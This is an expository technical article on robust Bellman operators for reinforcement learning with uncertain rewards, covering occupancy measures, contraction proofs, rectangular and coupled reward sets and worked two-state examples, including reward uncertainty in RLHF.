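# Robust Bellman operators for reinforcement learning under reward uncertainty: worst-case value functions and their fixed points

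## Background: decision processes, value functions and contractions

Robust Bellman operators are a dynamic programming tool for making decisions over time when the reward function is uncertain. The designer of an agent has a set of plausible reward functions instead of a single one, and looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the best worst-case result over that set. A robust Bellman operator approaches this problem one state at a time, using the worst plausible reward in the recursion that Richard Bellman devised for a known reward. The definitions and the main theorem come from the known-reward case.

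### Decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice using a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, rewards $r(s,a)$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

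The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) described it in terms of money, with a unit of income $n$ days from now worth $\gamma^n$ today. He noted that the undiscounted case, $\gamma = 1$, is substantially harder.

Some models let the reward depend on the next state as well. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this adds nothing when the transitions are known, because replacing the reward with its average over next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged.

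A very small example is enough for most purposes. An agent alternates between two states, A and B, at every step. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and $\gamma = 0.5$. There is only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide, but the example still has values, an occupancy measure and a Bellman operator.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind is a history-dependent policy, which assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so a table with one row per state describes it completely. We write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state.

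Grand-Clément's definition of the history includes past states and actions but not the rewards the agent received. An agent that knows the reward function can work these rewards out, but when the function is uncertain, leaving them out discards evidence about which function is the true one.

### Value, return and occupancy

The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state:

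$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \,\middle|\, s_0 = s \,\right].$$

In the example, an agent that starts in A collects rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Its value is $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$. An agent that starts in B collects the same rewards one step later, so its value is half as large, $2/3$.

The return is a single number, the average of the value function over starting states:

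$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_s p_0(s)\, v^\pi(s).$$

If the agent starts in A or B with equal probability, its return is 1.

There is a second way to compute the return, and it separates what the agent does from what the reward function pays for it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits^\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

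To get from here to the return, start with the discounted sum and take the expectation of each term. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $r(s,a)$ over all pairs, each weighted by the probability that the agent is at that pair at that step. Now collect all the terms that belong to the same pair. The factor in front of $r(s,a)$ is exactly $\mu^\pi(s,a)$, so

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \langle \mu^\pi, r \rangle.$$

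The return is the inner product of occupancy and reward. An agent that starts in A has occupancy $4/3$ in A and $2/3$ in B, so its return under rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ is $\tfrac{4}{3} r_A + \tfrac{2}{3} r_B$, which equals $4/3$ for the rewards above. Changing the reward function does not change the occupancy, so the return is linear in the rewards. It is generally not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing them also changes the occupancy. Grand-Clément attributes the better behaviour of problems with uncertain rewards to this difference.

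Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state have to come from somewhere, either from the starting distribution or from the states before it:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

In the example with a start in A, the equation for A reads $4/3 = 1 + 0.5 \times 2/3$. These equations, together with $\mu \ge 0$, describe a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides), and every point in it is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To recover the policy, divide the occupancy of each pair by the total for its state:

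$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

In a state with zero occupancy any choice will do, since the agent never gets there.

The occupancy measures of history-dependent policies satisfy the same equations. So for any starting distribution, every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and therefore the same return under every reward function. This means that a policy cannot achieve a higher return than the best stationary policy by using past states and actions.

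Optimising over the polytope is also easier than optimising over policies. As a function of the policy, the return can contain products of the probabilities chosen in different states, and mixing two good policies can give a bad one. In an example from Grand-Clément, two routes lead to a rewarding final state, one through state 1 and the other through state 2. One optimal policy takes the route through state 1 and would make the wrong move in state 2, which it never visits. Another does the reverse. A policy that mixes them evenly in every state ends up in the unrewarding final state half the time. The average of their occupancy measures, however, still satisfies the flow equations, and its return is the average of the two optimal returns. Solving an MDP then means maximising the linear function $\langle \mu, r \rangle$ over the polytope, which is a linear program.

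A drawback of occupancy measures is that they depend on the starting distribution $p_0$, so changing $p_0$ also changes the polytope. A value function gives the result from every starting state, which is why the Bellman recursion works with values. As the same example shows, a policy can be optimal for one starting distribution but act badly in states it never reaches from there. Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every starting distribution, or equivalently if its value is the highest possible in every state.

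### The Bellman operators

An operator, in this context, takes one function on the states and returns another. The Bellman evaluation operator for a stationary policy $\pi$ is

$$(T^\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right].$$

It gives the expected result of following $\pi$ for one step and then stopping with a final payment of $v(s')$, discounted by one step. If the final payment is the true value $v^\pi(s')$, stopping makes no difference, and the result is $v^\pi(s)$ again. In other words $T^\pi v^\pi = v^\pi$, and $v^\pi$ is a fixed point of $T^\pi$. In the example the fixed-point equations are

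$$v(A) = 1 + 0.5\, v(B), \qquad v(B) = 0 + 0.5\, v(A).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $v(A) = 1 + 0.25\, v(A)$, so $v(A) = 4/3$ and $v(B) = 2/3$, which match the infinite sums.

The Bellman optimality operator picks the best action in each state:

$$(T v)(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right].$$

Maximising over probability distributions on actions would give the same value as maximising over single actions. The bracketed expression for a random choice is an average of the expressions for the single actions, and an average never exceeds its largest term. So when the reward is known, the agent does not need to randomise.

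$T$ has a unique fixed point $v^*$, and $v^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy, including history-dependent ones, attains from $s$. Blackwell credited the solution of the discounted problem to a book by Howard. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes first shows that some policy attains $v^*$. If $\pi$ chooses in each state an action that attains the maximum in $T v^*$, then $T^\pi v^* = T v^* = v^*$, so $v^*$ is the value function of $\pi$. The proof then shows that no policy does better. Suppose an arbitrary policy acts for one step from $s$ and then receives a terminal reward of $v^*$ at the next state. Its expected discounted total is at most $(T v^*)(s) = v^*(s)$, because $T$ uses the best action. By the same argument over $H$ steps, the expected discounted rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the expected terminal reward are still at most $v^*(s)$. As $H$ grows, the terminal term goes to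 zero, so the policy's value is at most $v^*(s)$.

A stationary deterministic policy is thus uniformly optimal, so it is optimal for every starting distribution. The proof assumes that $T$ has a fixed point and that $T^\pi$ has only one. Without uniqueness, $T^\pi v^* = v^*$ would not show that $v^*$ is the value function of $\pi$. Both assumptions follow from the theory of contractions.

### Contractions and Banach's theorem

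To talk about convergence one needs a distance between value functions. The usual choice is the sup norm, the largest absolute entry:

$$\|u\|_\infty = \max_s |u(s)|.$$

The distance between $u$ and $v$ is then the largest gap between them at any state. An operator $F$ is a contraction if there is a number $\lambda < 1$, its modulus, such that

$$\|F u - F v\|_\infty \le \lambda \|u - v\|_\infty \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

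Stefan Banach stated the fixed-point theorem for such maps in 1922. In the finite-dimensional form given by Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, a contraction $F$ of a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point $u^*$, and repeated application of $F$ from any starting point $u$ converges to it with the error bound

$$\|F^k u - u^*\|_\infty \le \lambda^k \|u - u^*\|_\infty.$$

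To prove this, let $u_k = F^k u$. Each step $u_{k+1} - u_k$ is at most $\lambda$ times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps after step $k$ is bounded by a geometric series. The sequence therefore converges, and its limit is a fixed point because $F$ is continuous. The fixed point is unique because $F$ would leave the distance between two different fixed points unchanged, while a contraction must shrink it.

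The error bound contains the unknown $u^*$, so it cannot tell a programmer when to stop. The geometric series in the proof by Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, leads to a bound that needs only the first step:

$$\|u_k - u^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\lambda^k}{1-\lambda}\, \|u_1 - u_0\|_\infty.$$

In the A-B example, we start from a value of zero in both states and apply the operator repeatedly. The operator's modulus is 0.5, and the first step has length 1.

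| Iteration | Value in A | Value in B | True error | Bound from the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.333 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

The error halves at every iteration, which is exactly the rate Banach's theorem guarantees. The bound from the first step is 1.5 times the true error at every iteration. Convergence slows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction in the error takes 10 iterations at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 688 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

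Value iteration is this procedure with the optimality operator in place of the evaluation operator. It stops at an approximation, so we also need to know how good the resulting policy is. Grand-Clément proves that if $v$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$ in every state, then the policy that picks the best action according to $v$ loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from any starting state. This bound is $2\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $198\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

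It remains to check that the Bellman operators are contractions. In 1965 Blackwell published two conditions that together suffice, and they are usually easier to verify than the definition:

- Monotonicity: if $u(s) \le v(s)$ in every state, then $(Fu)(s) \le (Fv)(s)$ in every state.
- Discounting: there is a $\lambda < 1$ such that adding a constant $c \ge 0$ to $v$ in every state raises $Fv$ by at most $\lambda c$ in any state.

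To see why they suffice, let $d = \|u - v\|_\infty$. Then $u \le v + d$ in every state. Monotonicity gives $Fu \le F(v + d)$, and discounting gives $F(v + d) \le Fv + \lambda d$. Hence $Fu - Fv \le \lambda d$. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives $Fv - Fu \le \lambda d$, so $\|Fu - Fv\|_\infty \le \lambda \|u - v\|_\infty$, which is the contraction inequality.

Both Bellman operators satisfy the conditions with $\lambda = \gamma$. They are monotone because probabilities are nonnegative, so increasing $v$ cannot lower the average over next states. Adding $c$ to $v$ raises that average by $c$, because the probabilities sum to one, and multiplying by the discount factor makes the increase $\gamma c$. This increase is the same for every action, so the maximum over actions also rises by $\gamma c$. The rewards cancel out of the calculation.

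*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) applies the argument beyond finite models, to problems in which a state may have no best action, only a least upper bound on what its actions can achieve. A stationary policy that comes within $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ of that bound in every state is within $\epsilon$ of optimal overall.

Minima can be handled in the same way as maxima. Bertsekas proves that if every operator in a family is a contraction with the same modulus, then so is the operator that takes the lowest of their outputs in each state, provided that its outputs stay bounded. A robust evaluation operator takes such a minimum over plausible rewards, so by Banach's theorem it also has a unique fixed point. Banach's theorem does not show that this fixed point is the value of any policy. For the ordinary operators, showing this took a separate argument about an agent that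 acts for one step and then stops, and that argument used one fixed reward function throughout.

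## Sets of plausible rewards and the worst-case return

A reward uncertainty set $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function that the designer considers plausible. The transition probabilities and the discount factor remain known. A policy then has one return for each reward function in the set, and its robust return is the lowest of them:

$$J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi, r) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \langle \mu^\pi, r \rangle.$$

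We assume throughout that $\mathcal{R}$ is closed and bounded, so the minimum exists. The designer looks for the policy with the highest robust return, as if an adversary will see the policy and then pick the worst reward function for it in $\mathcal{R}$.

Suppose that in the A-B example one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the designer does not know which. Then $\mathcal{R} = \{(1,0), (0,1)\}$, where each pair lists the reward in A first. An agent that starts in A has a return of $4/3$ under the first reward function and $2/3$ under the second, so its robust return is $2/3$.

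Since the occupancy of a fixed policy does not depend on the reward, finding the worst reward for that policy means minimising a linear function over $\mathcal{R}$. As Grand-Clément notes, this is easy when $\mathcal{R}$ is a polytope. With uncertain transitions, finding the worst case can be NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known or expected), even when the uncertainty set is a polytope.

### Common forms of the set

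The simplest set is a finite list of candidates $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Adding weighted averages of the candidates leaves every policy's robust return unchanged, because the return is linear in the reward and so still reaches its minimum at one of the original candidates.

The averages do matter if the agent can observe its rewards. An example from Grand-Clément has one state and two actions. Either the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, or the reverse. With $\gamma = 0.5$, choosing evenly at random gives a robust return of 1, and no policy that ignores its rewards does better. An agent that chooses its first action evenly at random and sees the reward knows which action is better from then on, so its expected return is $1/2 + \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1.5$. If $\mathcal{R}$ also contains the averages, this advantage disappears, because one of them gives a reward of $1/2$ for both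 actions, and every policy has a return of exactly 1 under that reward function.

Other sets specify limits on the rewards instead of listing candidates:

- Intervals: each reward $r(s,a)$ lies between a lower and an upper bound.
- Polytopes: the rewards satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. "A is worth at least as much as B" becomes $r_A \ge r_B$.
- Norm balls: the whole table of rewards lies within a distance $\alpha$ of a nominal reward function $r_0$, so that $\|r - r_0\|_p \le \alpha$.

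Here $\|u\|_p = (\sum_i |u_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Setting $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean norm, and the limit $p = \infty$ gives the sup norm, whose ball is a box of equally wide intervals. A norm ball has only one radius to set. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, count this as an advantage when the designer has to learn the set from samples. Other sets contain the rewards that are sufficiently correlated with a proxy reward, and these matter for reward hacking.

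### Where the sets come from

A set of plausible rewards can come from estimation error. If the designer estimates each reward by averaging noisy observations, a confidence interval around each average gives the range of plausible values for that reward.

Human feedback is another source of reward uncertainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between a language model's responses and train the language model to score well on it. Many reward functions fit the comparisons almost equally well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) models the reward as a weighted sum of features of the response. It builds a confidence set around the best-fitting weights and optimises the policy against the worst weights in that set. People can also disagree, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) has a separate confidence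 set for each group of people.

Some methods instead use a lower bound on each response's reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) computes a lower confidence bound for every candidate response and selects the one with the highest bound. This amounts to treating the rewards as intervals and assuming that each reward takes the lowest value in its interval.

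Developers can also train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe worst-case optimisation over such an ensemble, which scores each response by the lowest reward any model gives it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes a minimum separately for each response.

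Taking the lowest score for each response separately can give a policy a lower value than taking the worst model for the policy as a whole. Suppose one model scores two responses at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. A policy that gives each response half the time has an expected reward of $1/2$ under either model. But the lowest score of each response is 0, so the policy's expected reward is 0 under the response-by-response minimum, a reward function that differs from both models.

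### The guarantee and its premise

Let $r^*$ be the true reward function. If $r^* \in \mathcal{R}$, then for every policy

$$J(\pi, r^*) \ge J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi),$$

because the right-hand side is a minimum over a set that includes $r^*$. The inequality concerns the expected return, so a single unlucky run can still earn less. It also gives no information about regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best return possible under $r^*$.

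If $r^*$ is outside $\mathcal{R}$, the guarantee does not hold. An agent in the A-B example that starts in either state with equal probability has occupancy 1 in each state, so its return is 1 under both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and its robust return is 1. If the true reward is $(1,-5)$, its return is $-4$. Computing the robust return would not reveal that $\mathcal{R}$ excludes the true reward.

A designer who knows how far outside the set $r^*$ can be still has a weaker bound. If some member of $\mathcal{R}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $r^*$ at every state-action pair, the policy's return under $r^*$ is at least $J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) - \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, since the total occupancy is $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the subtracted term is $100\epsilon$.

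A set estimated from data contains the true reward only with some probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, construct a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$. The policy with the best worst-case return over that region therefore achieves at least that return with probability at least $1-\beta$. The same argument works for rewards, because the policy can fall short of its worst-case return only if the region excludes the true reward.

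The confidence level has to apply to the entire reward function. If a designer estimates 20 rewards independently and gives each a 95% interval, the probability that all 20 intervals contain the true rewards is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Intervals of about 99.75% each are enough to raise this to 95%.

Ensembles of reward models usually come with no stated probability that the set contains the true reward. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which the members of an ensemble could share failure modes. If every model overrates the same bad response, their minimum overrates it too, and the true reward is outside the set.

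Enlarging $\mathcal{R}$ makes it more likely to contain the true reward but can only lower the robust return. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) measured a similar trade-off on small simulated stopping problems with uncertain transitions. At a 95% confidence level, the robust policy lost about 15% of its value under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy.

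### Rectangular and coupled sets

To use the worst reward in a recursion over states, it matters whether the adversary's choice in one state limits the choice in another. Let $\mathcal{R}_s$ be the set of reward vectors, one entry per action, that the members of $\mathcal{R}$ assign to state $s$. The set is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{R} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{R}_s,$$

which means that every combination of choices from the sets $\mathcal{R}_s$ gives a member of $\mathcal{R}$. It is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs, so that the adversary can also choose the reward of each action independently. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular. We call a set coupled if it is not s-rectangular.

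A set is s-rectangular if combining any two of its members, by copying some states from the first and the remaining states from the second, always gives another member of the set. Grand-Clément states this test for transitions. The list $\{(1,0),(0,1)\}$ fails because copying A from the second candidate and B from the first gives $(0,0)$, which is not in the list.

The rectangular hull $C(\mathcal{R})$ is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{R}$, and it equals the product of the sets $\mathcal{R}_s$. The hull of $\{(1,0),(0,1)\}$ has four members, the two candidates and the vectors $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If two candidates differ in each of 20 states, their hull has $2^{20}$ members, more than a million.

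To show all the kinds together, we give the agent two actions in A, left and right, which both lead to B. B still has one action. The agent starts in A or B with equal probability, and in A it chooses each action half the time.

| Set | Plausible rewards | Number of reward functions | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Left, right and B each pay 0 or 1 | 8 | 0 |
| s-rectangular | Exactly one of left and right pays 1; B pays 0 or 1 | 4 | 1/2 |
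| Coupled | Exactly one of left, right and B pays 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Hull of the coupled set | At most one of left and right pays 1; B pays 0 or 1 | 6 | 0 |

The hull includes a reward function that is zero everywhere, which the designer of the coupled set had ruled out. The robust return over the hull is therefore 0. The robust Bellman operators compute worst cases over the hull, so they can be too pessimistic on coupled sets.

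Intervals give an sa-rectangular set, while sets built from norm balls can be sa-rectangular, s-rectangular or coupled. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses either an interval for each state-action pair or a separate ball for each state, and the separate balls give an s-rectangular set. A single ball around the whole reward table is coupled when $p$ is finite and more than one state has uncertain rewards, because a large error in one state reduces the errors allowed in the others. The smallest s-rectangular set containing a single Euclidean ball of radius $\alpha$ is a product of balls of the same radius, one per state. With 100 states, this set contains reward functions at a distance of $10\alpha$ from the nominal one.

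Reward sets learned from human feedback are usually coupled as well. A reward model uses the same weights for every response, so changing the weights to lower one reward changes others too. Gadot and colleagues say the only reason to assume rectangularity is computational. They warn that a self-driving car trained with a rectangular reward set could become too cautious to approach its destination.

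### From uncertain transitions to uncertain rewards

The theory of rectangular sets began with uncertain transition probabilities. Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, whose uncertainty sets would now be called sa-rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, returned to the problem because optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in estimated transition probabilities. Iyengar, whose journal version appeared the same year, credited them with the first efficient methods for sets based on confidence regions. He treated the rewards as certain and took the term "rectangularity" from the economists Epstein and Schneider, who had used it in work on decisions with several possible priors.

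Iyengar also showed how rectangularity can give the wrong range of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. If the probability of blue is $p_b$, the ball is not green with probability $1/3 + p_b$, and given that it is not green, it is red with probability $(1/3)/(1/3 + p_b)$. The product is the probability of red, which is $1/3$ for every $p_b$. Rectangularity lets the adversary use one value of $p_b$ in the first step and another in the second. If $p_b$ can be anything from 0 to $2/3$, the probability of red then ranges from $1/9$ to 1.

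A dynamic adversary may choose new transition probabilities each time the agent returns to a state, while a static adversary must keep its first choice. Iyengar considered the dynamic version reasonable for road traffic, where conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but less so for fast data networks. He proved that under rectangularity a stationary policy has the same worst-case value against either adversary. Without rectangularity, the two values can differ. In the A-B example with rewards $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, an adversary who can switch between the candidates at every step always sets the current state's reward to 0.

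Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to s-rectangular sets (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*). In these sets, uncertainty can link the actions within a state. Wind in a navigation problem leads to such a set in *Set-based value operators for non-stationary Markovian environments* (2022). The same definitions apply to rewards, but most of the literature continued to study transitions. According to Gadot and colleagues, coupled rewards with known transitions had received little attention.

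### Two meanings of "robust value"

Papers on robust MDPs use the term "robust value function" for two different things. Kumar and colleagues take the minimum separately in each state:

$$v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}(s) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} v^\pi_r(s),$$

where $v^\pi_r$ is the value function of $\pi$ under the reward $r$. The adversary can use a different reward function for each starting state. Gadot and colleagues instead find one reward function that minimises the return from the starting distribution $p_0$, and take the policy's value function under that reward.

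In the A-B example, the values in A and B are $(4/3, 2/3)$ under the reward $(1,0)$ and $(2/3, 4/3)$ under $(0,1)$. The state-by-state minimum is therefore $2/3$ in both states, and so is its average over starting states. But the robust return from a uniform start is 1, because both reward functions give a return of 1. In general,

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\, v^\pi_{\mathcal{R}}(s) \le J_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi),$$

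since an adversary who can choose separately for each start does at least as much damage as one who must choose once.

The definition used by Gadot and colleagues avoids this gap, because the average of their value function over $p_0$ is always the robust return. However, their value function depends on where the agent starts. If the agent starts in A with probability 0.6, the worst reward is $(0,1)$ and the values are $(2/3, 4/3)$. If it starts in B with probability 0.6, the worst reward is $(1,0)$ and the values are $(4/3, 2/3)$. If it is equally likely to start in either state, both rewards are equally bad, so the definition does not determine a single value function.

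The two definitions agree on s-rectangular sets if every state has a positive starting probability. If the agent never reaches some state, the adversary's choice there does not affect the return, so a reward function can be worst for the starting distribution without being worst from that state. We use "robust value function" only for the state-by-state minimum, which does not depend on $p_0$.

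## The robust Bellman operators and why they contract

A policy's robust value function takes a minimum over whole reward functions, each of which applies at every state and every step. A robust Bellman operator instead takes the minimum separately at each state, inside the recursion. The two methods do not always give the same value. The operators contract either way, and the proof is short.

### The two operators and the order of moves

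For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$, the robust Bellman evaluation operator is

$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v)(s) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right].$$

This is the ordinary evaluation operator with the worst plausible reward at $s$. The robust Bellman optimality operator also chooses the best action probabilities at each state:

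$$(T_{\mathcal{R}} v)(s) = \max_{p \in \Delta(\mathcal{A})} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_a p(a)\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right],$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over actions.

The maximum is outside the minimum, so the agent moves first by committing to the probabilities $p$. The adversary then picks the worst reward, knowing $p$ but not which action the agent will draw.

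The value depends on the order in which the agent and the adversary move. In the earlier example with a single state and two actions, one action has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. If we set $v = 0$ to leave out future values, the agent does best by picking each action with probability $1/2$, which gives $1/2$. If the adversary had to move first, the agent would see which action has reward 1 and choose it, getting 1. If the adversary could wait until the agent had drawn its action, the agent would get 0.

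The example also shows that the agent may have to randomise, which it never needs to do when the reward is known. With a known reward, the agent maximises a linear function of $p$. Taking the minimum over rewards makes this function concave, and a concave function can peak at a mixture of actions. For an sa-rectangular set, the adversary minimises the reward of each action separately, whatever the probabilities are, so the function is again linear in $p$ and some single action is optimal.

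Adding weighted averages of the members of $\mathcal{R}$ to the set leaves both operators and the robust return unchanged. Once the averages are in the set, it no longer matters whether the agent or the adversary moves first. In the example, an adversary who moves first can choose a reward of $1/2$ for both actions, so the agent gets $1/2$ whatever it does. In general, the order doesn't matter because of the minimax theorem for functions that are linear in each player's choice.

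### The proof

The proof uses one inequality. If $f$ and $g$ are two functions on the same set, their minima differ by at most the largest difference between the functions:

$$\left|\min f - \min g\right| \le \max |f - g|.$$

At a point where $g$ is smallest, $f$ is at most $\min g + \max|f-g|$, so $\min f$ is too. Exchanging $f$ and $g$ gives the other direction, so $|\min f - \min g| \le \max|f-g|$. The same inequality holds for maxima because $\max f = -\min(-f)$.

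Take two value functions $u$ and $v$, a state $s$ and action probabilities $p$. Let $f(r)$ be the expression inside the minimum when the next states have values $u$, and let $g(r)$ be the same expression when they have values $v$.

1. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward:
$$f(r) - g(r) = \gamma \sum_a p(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[u(s') - v(s')].$$
2. The double sum is an average of differences, none of which is larger than $\|u-v\|_\infty$ in absolute value. So $|f(r) - g(r)| \le \gamma \|u-v\|_\infty$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$.
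3. By the inequality for minima, $|\min_r f(r) - \min_r g(r)| \le \gamma \|u-v\|_\infty$.
4. Setting $p = \pi(\cdot \mid s)$ turns the two minima into $(T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} u)(s)$ and $(T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v)(s)$. The bound holds in every state, so $\|T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} u - T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v\|_\infty \le \gamma \|u - v\|_\infty$.
5. For the optimality operator, treat the two minima in step 3 as functions of $p$. They differ by at most $\gamma\|u-v\|_\infty$ for every $p$, so by the inequality for maxima their largest values do too. Hence $\|T_{\mathcal{R}} u - T_{\mathcal{R}} v\|_\infty \le \gamma \|u - v\|_\infty$.

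Both operators are therefore contractions with modulus $\gamma$. By Banach's theorem each has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point. No smaller modulus would work, because adding a constant $c$ to $v$ in every state raises the output of each operator by exactly $\gamma c$.

### What the proof assumes

To see what each assumption does, suppose the rewards in the A-B example vary independently, within $[0.5, 1]$ at A and $[0, 1]$ at B. The discount factor is still 0.5.

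**Rewards bounded below.** Suppose the designer knows only that the reward in A is at most 1. The adversary can then make the reward arbitrarily negative, so the worst case in A is $-\infty$ for every $v$. The operator therefore does not return a value function, and step 3 would subtract one infinity from another. If A had a second action with a bounded reward, the optimality operator would still be finite in A, since the agent could give the first action probability zero.

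With finitely many states and actions, the proof needs no upper bound on the rewards, because the worst-case reward is at most the reward under any single member of $\mathcal{R}$, which is finite. With infinitely many states, even a known reward could be unbounded across states. Iyengar allows a countably infinite state space and assumes bounded rewards, which ensures that the operator maps bounded functions to bounded functions.

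The contraction argument needs a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma = 1$, step 2 shows only that the distance between two value functions does not grow, so a fixed point may not exist, and if one does, it may not be unique. For the intervals above, the fixed-point equations become $v(A) = 0.5 + v(B)$ and $v(B) = v(A)$, which contradict each other. Starting from zero, the iterates are $(0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(1, 0.5)$, $(1, 1)$ and so on, and they grow without bound. If the worst reward were 0 in both states, every pair with $v(A) = v(B)$ would be a fixed point.

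Requiring the bounded set $\mathcal{R}$ to be closed as well only guarantees that some reward attains the minimum. If we remove the endpoint at A, so that the reward there lies in $(0.5, 1]$, the greatest lower bound is still 0.5. Replacing the minimum with an infimum therefore gives the same operator as before, with the same contraction rate. Iyengar uses an infimum to prove the contraction for uncertain transitions. He picks a transition distribution within $\epsilon$ of the infimum, obtains the bound $\gamma\|u-v\|_\infty + 2\epsilon$, and lets $\epsilon$ go to zero. Without the endpoint, however, no reward function in the set is the worst. Each one gives the agent a value in A above that of the fixed point, although some come arbitrarily close.

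The robust Bellman operators contract even when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The proof treats each state separately, so the worst rewards at different states need not belong to the same reward function. Grand-Clément makes this point about uncertain transitions, and Gadot and colleagues state that both operators for uncertain rewards contract for any uncertainty set. For example, with the coupled set $\{(1,0),(0,1)\}$, the worst reward is 0 in each state, so the operator maps $(v(A), v(B))$ to $(0.5\,v(B),\, 0.5\,v(A))$. This halves every distance, and the fixed point is 0 in both states.

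The rectangular hull of $\mathcal{R}$ gives the same operator as $\mathcal{R}$, because the minimum at $s$ involves only the rewards that members of $\mathcal{R}$ assign to $s$. In an s-rectangular set, one reward function can attain the minimum in every state at once. No member of $\{(1,0),(0,1)\}$ does, since neither assigns 0 to both states. The fixed point exists in both cases, but whether it is the worst-case value depends on whether a single reward function can attain all the minima.

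### Evaluation with known transitions

When only the rewards are uncertain, the evaluation operator simplifies further. The term with $v$ does not contain $r$, so it can be moved outside the minimum:

$$T^\pi_{\mathcal{R}} v = \rho^\pi + \gamma P^\pi v, \qquad \rho^\pi(s) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a).$$

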